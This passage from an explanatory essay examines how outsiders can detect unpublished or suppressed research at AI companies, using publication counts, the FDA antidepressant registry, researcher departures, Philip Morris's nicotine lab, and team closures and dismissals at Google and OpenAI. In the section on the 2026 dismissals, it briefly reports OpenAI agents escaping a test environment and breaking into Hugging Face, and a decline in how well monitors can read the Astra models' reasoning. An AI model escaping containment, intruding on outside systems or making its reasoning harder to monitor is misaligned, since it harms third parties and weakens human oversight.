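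Counts of safety papers can disagree even about which topic is largest. In that data, research on attacks that fool models was the biggest area in 2020. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers a partly different set of conferences and groups the topics differently, puts interpretability and related attempts to understand models at 56% of safety papers in the same year. Both samples are tiny. The first has 26 safety papers for 2020, and the percentages in *Whose Safety?* are consistent with a total of 34.

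The counts agree better on harms to users' minds. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Ten concerned cognitive or mental health. Only two concerned addiction, and none concerned deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because an AI does the work. They also searched the technical documentation of seven model families, including ChatGPT's, and found that companies gave these risks little attention there too.

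Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the gap, which they describe as largely their own perception. Regulators already require work on hate speech and illegal content. A researcher can spot a violent answer in a single message, while dependence may show only across many conversations. People choose problems where they expect quick progress, and companies have little commercial reason to encourage customers to use a product less. Academics also tend to follow the industry's lead. If so, comparing companies with universities is less reassuring than it looks, because universities may have overlooked the same risks by following the companies.

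All these counts would be zero for a company that never studied addiction, and also for one that ran five studies of it and published none.

### The number that medicine has and AI lacks

An outsider needs to know how many studies each company began to tell those two companies apart. Medicine has such a number for many drug trials. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must first register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results, including the raw data. The FDA's reviews therefore cover these trials whether or not a journal published them.

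In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used those reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical literature for each trial and asked the manufacturers about any they could not find.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
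|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive. According to the FDA, 51% of the trials were positive.

Once a list of trials exists, a missing paper is strong evidence that the trial's result was not positive. In this sample, 61% of the trials without a positive result went unpublished, compared with 3% of the positive ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 23. But Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had held the papers back or journals had rejected them.

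It can also be hard to tell whether a result is public. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that only nine were completely unpublished. Another 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and most of those articles did not address the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. An AI company can similarly put an unfavorable result in the appendix of a system card, where a search of papers would miss it.

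Reporting later improved. Clinical trials had to be registered from 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). By the same paper's count, they had accurately reported 11% of the negative trials of the older drugs. The sample is small and other things changed over those years, but the timing is consistent with registration making bad results harder to leave unreported.

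AI research has no such register. Strauss and colleagues note that drug makers, carmakers and airlines face independent testing and mandatory disclosure that have no equivalent in AI. Drug companies must also submit their trials to the FDA to get approval to sell a drug. An AI company can study its users by querying conversations it already holds, and it can sell the product whatever it finds. A register for AI would need a rule about which of those queries count as studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that companies list their experiments, even without the results, which would supply much of the missing count of studies.

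### Before and after a departure

When there is no register, outsiders can also look for hidden work by checking what a company publishes after a researcher leaves. If the company stops publishing on a risk soon after its specialist leaves, an outsider may suspect that the company wanted the research to stop, or that the specialist left because the company would not publish the results.

An invented example shows how to test that suspicion. A company published six papers on AI persuasion in the two years before its specialist left and two in the two years after. Over the same periods, its papers on all other subjects fell by 20%, from 30 to 24. If persuasion papers had fallen at the same rate, the company would have published about 4.8 of them after the departure. The shortfall that needs explaining is therefore about 2.8 papers, not the full drop of four.

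A shortfall of that size could easily be luck. Suppose the departure made no difference and output on persuasion followed the same 20% decline. There would then be eight later papers for every ten earlier ones, so each of the company's eight papers had an 8 in 18 chance, or 44%, of appearing in the later period. The chance of two or fewer appearing then is about 23%. If the company had published 60 papers before and 20 after, the chance of so few later papers would be well under one in a thousand, but hardly any company publishes that much on a single risk.

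Allowing for publication delay can change the result. If the two later papers came out within a few months of the departure, the specialist probably finished the research before leaving. Moving both periods nine months later could then change the count from six papers before and two after to eight and none. A split that extreme would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. As with job advertisements, the outsider should choose the delay before counting, because trying several and reporting the most striking result will often produce a suspicious drop.

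When a specialist leaves, publications tend to fall whatever the reason, so a drop is more informative if several other specialists stay but also stop publishing. A company may also wind down a topic for ordinary reasons, and its specialists may then leave because they have nothing left to do. In that case, new projects stop before the departure, although papers already in progress may still appear afterward.

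Papers that researchers publish after leaving a company can help explain why it published nothing on a risk. Confidentiality agreements often prevent former employees from releasing company data, so a new paper on the same risk is usually a new study. If it appears quickly, the researcher clearly still cared about the topic and could study it elsewhere, so the old employer is more likely to have been the obstacle. But the employer may have provided too little time or computing power rather than banned publication.

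Outsiders can also compare what researchers published before and after joining a company. Someone who wrote three papers a year on chatbot dependence at a university, and none after joining, may have run into the company's publication rules or may simply be doing a different job. To help tell which, outsiders can compare that person with newcomers who used to publish just as much on harmless subjects.

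### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's research on jobs is a good test case because a named researcher left, the company was accused of publishing selectively, and many more papers followed.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers and outside co-authors published *GPTs are GPTs*, an estimate of the share of work in different occupations that language models could affect. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, later led the company's economic research team. That team was part of the AGI Readiness team until AGI Readiness ended, and then moved under Chatterji, the new chief economist.

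Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. That December, *WIRED* reported claims by people familiar with the matter that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable economic findings, such as which jobs AI might replace, and preferred to promote favourable ones. At least one other member of the team had left, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

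eWeek and Gizmodo give significantly different accounts of Cunningham's farewell message. According to eWeek, Cunningham described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* omits the tension and describes the team as "pretty much functioning" as that arm, which implies that the researchers had already given in to the pressure. Neither account identifies a particular study whose results OpenAI held back.

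After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal message, writing that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that the company should offer a remedy when it publishes bad news, or that it should hesitate to publish bad news at all. The message fits the sources' description of a more cautious company, but it does not confirm that anyone suppressed a result.

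A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, replied that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. His reply, like Meta's count of approved studies, makes neglect less likely but doesn't address the accusation, which was about which findings the team could publish. Gizmodo adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose career had been in managing political damage. This gave someone with an interest in the company's image authority over its economists, but it doesn't show how he used that authority.

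### What OpenAI then published about jobs

OpenAI's output on job losses grew after Cunningham left, whereas a ban on such research should have reduced it. The study of 921 occupations came out in April 2026, about seven months after his departure and four months after the *WIRED* report. OpenAI estimated that 18% of American jobs faced a relatively high risk of automation, 24% were likely to be reorganised, 12% could grow and 46% would see less immediate change. It stressed that these were not predictions of job losses.

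Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), the first report on the study, described the 24% as roles in which employment could shrink even though people would still lead the work. Nine days later, OpenAI wrote in its own summary that these jobs were "likely to reorganize rather than disappear" and that any loss of labour would be confined to "some activities". The summary is gentler than the news report, but OpenAI had published the study, so this is at most favourable presentation.

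The evidence suggested little effect on unemployment so far. Axios reported that AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in the highest-risk occupations, but that workers there were using it for less than a quarter of those tasks. Since early 2024, unemployment had risen less in those occupations than in some that were much less exposed to AI. OpenAI cautioned that this did not prove AI was having no effect, because the first changes might come in hiring, wages or entry-level jobs.

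Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effects on the labour market so far appeared small and somewhat mixed. An outsider might suspect that a company with a product to sell had chosen a similar result because it was reassuring, but these economists have no such product.

Research on young workers is less comforting. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, a paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a notable fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, especially software development and customer service. Unemployment rates for whole occupations can hide such a fall. Outsiders would therefore learn more by asking OpenAI whether its economists have compared younger and older workers, and what they found, than by asking whether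 the company studies job losses. The broader question would only produce a list of reports.

That list is now fairly long. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* applied the April method to the European Union. The same month, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme to support outside economists, whose first group included researchers from Chicago, Berkeley and Harvard. In September, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) looked at people who use AI for tasks outside their usual roles. In October, OpenAI released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Independent economists can compare those figures with employment statistics and publish whatever they find, which limits the company's control over the conclusions. In November, OpenAI and Upwork reported that freelance projects involving AI had larger budgets.

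Several of these reports emphasise new kinds of work more than lost jobs, the pattern *WIRED*'s sources described. One would also expect this pattern from a company whose best data is about how people use its product, because ChatGPT's logs contain far more about workers who have taken up AI than about workers who have lost their jobs to it.

Anthropic offers an imperfect comparison. In September 2026 its economists published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. OpenAI's April study contains no such forecast. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about job losses for some time, so an alarming scenario suited the company's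 public position. Scenarios also differ from findings about what has already happened, because a company can publish them without revealing anything uncomfortable in its own data.

Korinek and colleagues thank Cunningham for comments on an earlier version of their paper. Cunningham had by then moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The acknowledgement shows that Cunningham was still interested in the economics of AI, but it shows almost nothing about what Cunningham had wanted to publish at OpenAI.

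OpenAI also has defenders among its collaborators. *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, in National Review, came from a writer who had been working with the company and was impressed by its commitment to sharing what it learned with decision-makers and the public. A collaborator can vouch for the projects they joined, but *WIRED*'s sources were describing findings that OpenAI never shared outside the company, so both accounts could be accurate.

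The 2026 publications are evidence against a ban on publishing about automation, so the simplest version of the accusation was wrong or soon became out of date. They don't rule out the narrower claim that OpenAI held back particular findings in 2025. The April study might contain those findings, or the company might have started it after the criticism. Researchers had been estimating occupations' exposure to AI since at least 2023, so four months could have been enough to produce a new version.

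### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and then its AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 after more than six years. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives an unusually direct account of the company's limits on publishing. Brundage wrote that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics" that mattered because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles. Brundage thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but said the limits had "become too much".

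Brundage's post is good evidence that review at OpenAI reduced what one senior researcher published. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he also praises the company in the post and recommends working there. The post is much weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed findings. Brundage complains about topics, which could just as easily be policy opinions that might embarrass the company as data about its products, and he doesn't mention any unwelcome result.

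Gizmodo presents the publishing limits as the reason Brundage left. He also gave other reasons, including a lack of time for important research and a wish to be less biased and more independent, and found it hard to say which mattered most. When a researcher leaves a company and then publishes a great deal, outsiders can't tell from the publication record alone whether the company had restricted publication or the researcher had lacked time.

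The departure also interrupted Brundage's team's work on a framework for describing levels of AI capability. Brundage hoped to publish a related paper with OpenAI. If such a paper never appears, the most likely explanation is that its main author changed jobs.

A trend that began before a researcher left can also look like a result of the departure if the count starts on that date. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks keywords in 180 OpenAI publications from 2015 to 2025. The word "policy" was most prominent between 2017 and 2019 and then declined, while "safety", "risk" and later "alignment" became more common. Brundage's exit can't explain most of the decline in "policy", which happened while Brundage was still at OpenAI and, for part of that time, running policy research.

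### When the whole company publishes less

A drop in papers on one risk means little if the company is publishing less about everything. Publishing has declined across the industry. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with at least one industry author had declined markedly since a peak between 2018 and 2021.

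Google DeepMind is the clearest case among the large laboratories. In the data collected by Strauss and colleagues, its output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite a 2025 report by the journalists Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris that DeepMind might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. They add that DeepMind was changing from a pure research laboratory into one that develops a product, Gemini, and that product teams have less time for papers. Finke had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that getting permission to publish was becoming harder, but this account is second-hand and doesn't establish which papers the company refused.

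Part of the fall may be unrelated to DeepMind, because Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also showed notable declines in the same data. Universities don't usually hide papers from competitors, so the database may have been slow to add recent work, or the keywords may have missed newer terms. An outsider who looked only at DeepMind would have blamed its publication rules for the whole fall.

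Competitive secrecy and suppression should affect different papers. A company worried about rivals will mainly hold back research that helps build better models. If its papers on capabilities fall from 100 to 60 and its papers on harms from 20 to 12, both have dropped by 40%, and a general restriction on publishing is enough to explain it. If the papers on harms fall from 20 to 4 while the rest fall by 40%, competition is a poor explanation for the difference. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for DeepMind with reliable data. It would need to exclude the laboratory's work in other sciences, which one of Finke's readers noted is easier to publish than research on language models.

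Sometimes a company announces a change in research priorities before the papers stop. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said that it was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that the team was changing direction because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable.

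Interpretability's share of safety research had already been shrinking elsewhere. *Whose Safety?* found that the wider group of research that includes it fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, though the number of such papers almost certainly rose because the field grew so much. If Anthropic publishes fewer complete explanations of its models in 2027, outsiders will have a reason that the company gave in advance, which deserves more weight than one given after someone notices the gap.

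The announcement does contain a better clue to unpublished research. Lindsey wrote that the new tools were already forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Someone at Anthropic probably measured how often the tools fail before reaching that judgement.

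## Team closures and dismissals

A company that closes a research team confirms that it once had people who could study the team's subject. This makes neglect a less likely explanation for a gap in its published research. But the closure is much weaker evidence of what the team found. The team may have found something unwelcome, or it may have run out of time or money before finding anything. Its staff may also be doing the same work under another manager.

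### The nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris

In 1980 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, where he worked with Paul Mele. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. DeNoble described the work under oath in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, when the US government later sued the tobacco companies.

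The researchers first needed a good test of how rewarding nicotine was. They put each rat in a chamber with two levers, one that sent nicotine into the rat's vein and one that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more often and kept pressing it. Earlier experimenters had used food to induce the behaviour, so it was hard to tell whether the animals wanted the food or the nicotine. DeNoble's team managed without food by delivering each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13.

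They then gave some rats a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not seek nicotine. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects only elsewhere in the body kept pressing. The study used about 18 rats and found nicotine less rewarding than cocaine. DeNoble considered the result one indicator of addictiveness, but insufficient by itself. A 1994 Deseret News report, *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*, went further and said the researchers had concluded that nicotine was addictive.

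| Date | What happened, according to DeNoble |
|---|---|
| Late 1982 | He sought permission to publish, and briefed executives in New York. One asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever" |
| January 1983 | Philip Morris approved the paper, which the journal *Psychopharmacology* then accepted |
| Early 1983 | Lawyers arrived and spent about six months reviewing and copying the laboratory's documents |
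| July 1983 | Managers told him to withdraw the paper, two months before its publication date |
| November 1983 | A senior executive watched the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer |
| January 1984 | Managers told the laboratory to expand |
| 5 April 1984 | Managers closed it, and ordered him to stop the experiments and kill the animals |
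| 1986 | He and Mele resubmitted the paper. After a company lawyer threatened action, they withdrew it again |

DeNoble says managers told him that the reason for the closure was that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. If accurate, this would establish the motive, but it is his recollection, about twenty years later, of what he was told. Other evidence supports parts of his account. The journal's editor, Herbert Barry, confirmed in 1994 that the company had forced the withdrawal, which he called highly unusual. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* quotes a draft report in which Philip Morris's outside lawyers connected DeNoble's study with a point that would "strengthen the adverse case" on addiction.

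The best evidence of motive comes from the laboratory's other experiments. In one, rats needed higher doses over time to show the same effects, a sign of tolerance, and Philip Morris refused permission to publish. In another, the researchers stopped giving rats nicotine and saw no change in their behaviour. A manager's memo called this result "most important for PM and the industry", and DeNoble says it was the only study he was encouraged to publish. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes how Philip Morris long denied that nicotine was addictive and in 1994 still relied on a definition that required intoxication, withdrawal symptoms and tolerance. The lack of withdrawal symptoms suited that position, but the tolerance did not. Both results came from the same small group working with rats, so doubts about its methods poorly explain why the company treated them differently.

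In 1994 Philip Morris replied that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of it had appeared in print. This was true, but a company that publishes selectively could say the same. Philip Morris would not comment on the withdrawn paper. In 2006 a federal court found "overwhelming evidence" that the major cigarette manufacturers had run an illegal racketeering enterprise, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016). That ruling covered far more than one laboratory, so it does not by itself show why this one closed.

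Philip Morris may have kept some of the laboratory's findings secret for commercial reasons. The team found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, were more rewarding together than their separate effects would predict. The company supported this work but gave acetaldehyde a code name and never let the team publish. A colleague calculated that the levels of the two substances predicted which cigarettes sold best, and any company would want to keep that from its rivals. Managers also told DeNoble they feared that people would misinterpret the research if it got out, so the company may have had both motives.

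A week after the closure, the company asked DeNoble to come back and open a safe. The equipment, the animals and all the data were gone. But the laboratory had sent its formal reports to the company's central files, so the company still had the nicotine results. The laboratory's 1983 annual report, which included them, later became a government exhibit.

Outsiders could see very little of this in 1984. A 1981 paper on how rats reacted to nicotine showed that Philip Morris had the necessary skills. Barry knew about the withdrawn paper but considered the matter confidential. DeNoble had also sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, an addiction researcher he knew from an earlier job. So at least two people outside the company could have confirmed that the study existed, but the public learned of it only in 1994, when a congressman released the paper. Henningfield then estimated that the withdrawal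 had set the field back at least six years.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Google's dispute with its ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, began with a paper on the dangers of large language models. In late 2020, managers asked Gebru either to retract the paper or to remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper had overlooked relevant research and had reached internal reviewers too late. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company.

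As in the Philip Morris case, Google objected to a particular paper, and researchers who had worked on it soon lost their jobs. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at a conference in March 2021, and anyone could read it. It drew largely on published research and did not depend on secret measurements of Google's products. It argued that ever larger models consumed too much energy, absorbed prejudice from their training data and produced fluent text that people could mistake for understanding. The case is good evidence that Google resisted criticism from its own staff, but it does little to show that Google was hiding a result.

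The Next Web's *Google channels Big Tobacco with dystopian research censorship* (2021) repeats a more serious allegation. A researcher had told Business Insider that Google's lawyers were crossing out references to "fairness" and "bias", and that scientists had been told to change their results. If this is true, Google was suppressing findings. But the article is an opinion piece repeating an anonymous interview, and it does not identify a study whose original and altered results anyone could compare.

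### Teams that companies broke up or absorbed

Most closures at AI companies since then have had no withdrawn paper at their centre.

| Team | What the company did | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society (March 2023) | Cut the remaining team during company-wide layoffs | An earlier reorganisation had already moved most of them to other teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI (November 2023) | Split the team up | Mostly to generative AI products |
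| OpenAI, Superalignment (May 2024) | Dissolved it after both leaders resigned | To other research teams, though many soon left |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (October 2024) | Disbanded it as its leader left | To other teams |
| OpenAI, Model Behavior (September 2025) | Merged it into a larger research team | To the team that refines models after their initial training |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (February 2026) | Disbanded it | To other roles in the company |

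The Mission Alignment team explained OpenAI's purpose to its staff and the public, so its closure is almost no evidence about hidden research. The Model Behavior team had worked on sycophancy, a known problem with ChatGPT. Joining the people who refine the models could have made its research more useful or left less time for it.

Microsoft's team had warned that the company's image generator could threaten artists' livelihoods. Microsoft may have found the team inconvenient because of this warning, but it was cutting about 10,000 jobs across the company at the time. It also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, so it still had some capacity to study such risks.

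Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a common sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then executives lose interest and the team's funding shrinks. Some staff speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation, announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. All of this can happen without a secret finding. A team's survival also doesn't prove that its company welcomes bad news, since Meta considered disbanding its research on users' mental health in 2021 but kept it.

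OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 after a long disagreement with the company's leadership over priorities. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he wrote safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, which suggests research the team couldn't complete more than results it was forbidden to publish. In June, about three weeks after the team's end became public, OpenAI did release some unfinished work, on finding interpretable concepts inside GPT-4. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, were among the authors.

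Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, gives more reason for suspicion. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he estimated that departures had cut the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 30 to 16. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over publication. But he thought people were "individually giving up", and said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. Kokotajlo had left in April, before most of the departures he described, and could not speak to everyone's reasons. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial, but did not address the claim about publishing.

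The end of AGI Readiness has an even more ordinary explanation. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) notes that Miles Brundage's job had narrowed as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and suggests that losing the economists to Ronnie Chatterji may have finally led him to leave. OpenAI also offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent research. A company afraid of what he might reveal would have less reason to support his work, although Brundage worried that accepting the offer could compromise his independence.

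### Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

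Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Speaking to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident.

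Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by human monitors. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to end it, but it did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra models to *The Information*.

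OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly against them because they worked closely with outsiders. In their letter, the researchers confirm some of the conduct, including Wang's access to the email and Balesni's sharing of edited material, but dispute that it was improper. OpenAI has not released enough detail for the public to judge whether its rules were clear or whether it applies them equally to staff in other departments.

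Public criticism alone is a doubtful explanation for the dismissals. All three had posted about AI's dangers in September, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow frontier AI development, so dismissing only three people would be a very selective way to punish dissent. Korbak had also written on 11 September that he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. Working with outside evaluators was rarer, so it would explain somewhat better why these three were chosen, although Wang's stated offence had nothing to do with METR.

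The dates don't help much either. OpenAI dismissed the researchers within days of cancelling a model, signing a safety pledge at the White House and becoming part of a reported federal investigation. So much happened that autumn that almost any dismissal would have fallen close to some embarrassing event.

The firings also could not have hidden METR's main findings, because METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. The unfinished work on Astra is more relevant. Korbak and colleagues say that he was helping to find the cause of a drop in how well people could monitor those models by reading their reasoning. OpenAI clearly knew about the drop and had begun to study it, and a senior colleague had said publicly that this kind of monitoring was getting worse. Outsiders don't know the cause. OpenAI might be keeping it private because it is unwelcome or would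 reveal how the models work, or nobody may have found it yet.

Later events could make one explanation for the dismissals more plausible. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. A dispute about procedure would be a more plausible explanation if OpenAI gives evaluators the continuing access that Sam Altman promised in September and publishes clear rules for working with them. If OpenAI withdraws that access and abandons the research on Astra, it becomes more plausible that the dismissals were an attempt to limit what outsiders learn.

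### How often teams close anyway

Before treating a closure as suspicious, an outsider needs to know how often companies close such teams for other reasons. No public register of closures exists, but OpenAI's record allows a rough estimate. The table above lists four OpenAI teams that closed or merged in the roughly 2.9 years between January 2024 and November 2026. If OpenAI had between five and ten comparable teams at any time, which is a guess, then each team's yearly chance of closing or merging was roughly 14% to 28% (4 ÷ (10 × 2.9) to 4 ÷ (5 × 2.9)). Mergers that reporters missed would raise the estimate. Other companies may reorganise less, since OpenAI grew and changed unusually fast.

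Suppose a team has a 20% chance of closing in a given year for ordinary reasons, and an unwelcome finding creates an independent 20% chance that managers close it because of that finding. A team with such a finding then has a 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%, chance of closing within the year, compared with 20% for a team without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If an outsider initially thought there was a 10% chance that the team had an unwelcome, unpublished finding, the closure would raise that estimate to only about 17%.

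The same closure would be much stronger evidence of suppression at a company that rarely reorganised. If the yearly chance of an ordinary closure were 2%, the ratio would be almost 11 and the 10% would rise to about 55%. Because AI companies reorganise often, one that wants to bury a finding can close a team with less suspicion, even if most reorganisations are innocent.

The withdrawal of an accepted paper can be stronger evidence than the closure itself. Suppose a company withdraws one in 10% of the closures that follow an unwelcome finding, and in 0.5% of other closures. A withdrawal then multiplies the odds that the closure followed an unwelcome finding by a further 20, which raises the probability from 17% to about 80%. These percentages are invented, but Barry's surprise in 1983 suggests that the 0.5% should indeed be very small. A withdrawal also identifies a particular study, which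 a closure rarely does.

Missing data is harder to interpret. Companies delete files to comply with privacy law or retention schedules, and a departing team may have moved its records. Deletion is more suspicious when it covers one disputed study but not similar ones, or when it breaks the company's usual schedule. An order to stop experiments halfway through is also suspicious, because managers planning a reorganisation would normally let inexpensive experiments finish, and it is more so if the team had recently been told to expand.

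Philip Morris deactivated DeNoble's pass, and a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. These details add almost no evidence of suppression, because companies often treat people they dismiss this way, whatever the reason.

Outsiders don't need access to a company's files to look for withdrawn papers. They can compare a conference's advance programme with the talks given, and ask journal editors whether the company has withdrawn a paper after acceptance. Editors may refuse to answer, as Barry might have if asked in 1983. He kept the withdrawal confidential for eleven years and confirmed it only when the Food and Drug Administration and a congressman asked him.

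## References to studies that were never released

Companies sometimes mention research they haven't released. A safety report may promise further study of a risk, or an executive may quote an internal figure in an interview. These references usually identify a research question, which team closures rarely do, and outsiders can hold the company to its wording. How much a reference proves depends on what kind it is.

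| Kind of reference | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to study a risk | The company has noticed the risk | Whether anyone began the work |
| A vague mention of internal research | Somebody looked at the question | How thoroughly they looked, and what they found |
| A figure without its method | Somebody produced a result | What the figure measures |
| A statement that the company is withholding a result | A result exists, and the company has chosen to keep it back | What the result is, and whether the stated reason is the real one |

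A company's promise to study a risk is the weakest evidence that it did so, but it shows that someone there had thought of the risk. If the company then publishes nothing, its staff may not have got round to the study, may have avoided it, or may still be working on it. A vague mention of "internal testing" is better evidence that work took place, but the phrase could describe anything from an employee trying the product for an afternoon to a trial with hundreds of participants.

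A company's explicit statement that it has an unpublished result is good evidence that the result exists, because companies have little reason to invent a result that they refuse to show. The main exception is a company that exaggerates an unpublished result to look more advanced than its rivals.

### A promise that took seven months

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is the safety report for a model that can hold spoken conversations. It says that during early testing, some users spoke as if they were forming a bond with the model, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers but doesn't say how many people made such remarks. The report calls these cases apparently benign and says, "We intend to further study the potential for emotional reliance".

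The report is dated 8 August 2024. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies on 21 March 2025, about seven and a half months later.

The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined how people used ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which used a language model to look for one sign of emotional involvement, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. They drew partly on data from GPT-4o testing, so the material behind the system card's vague mention did eventually contribute to a published study.

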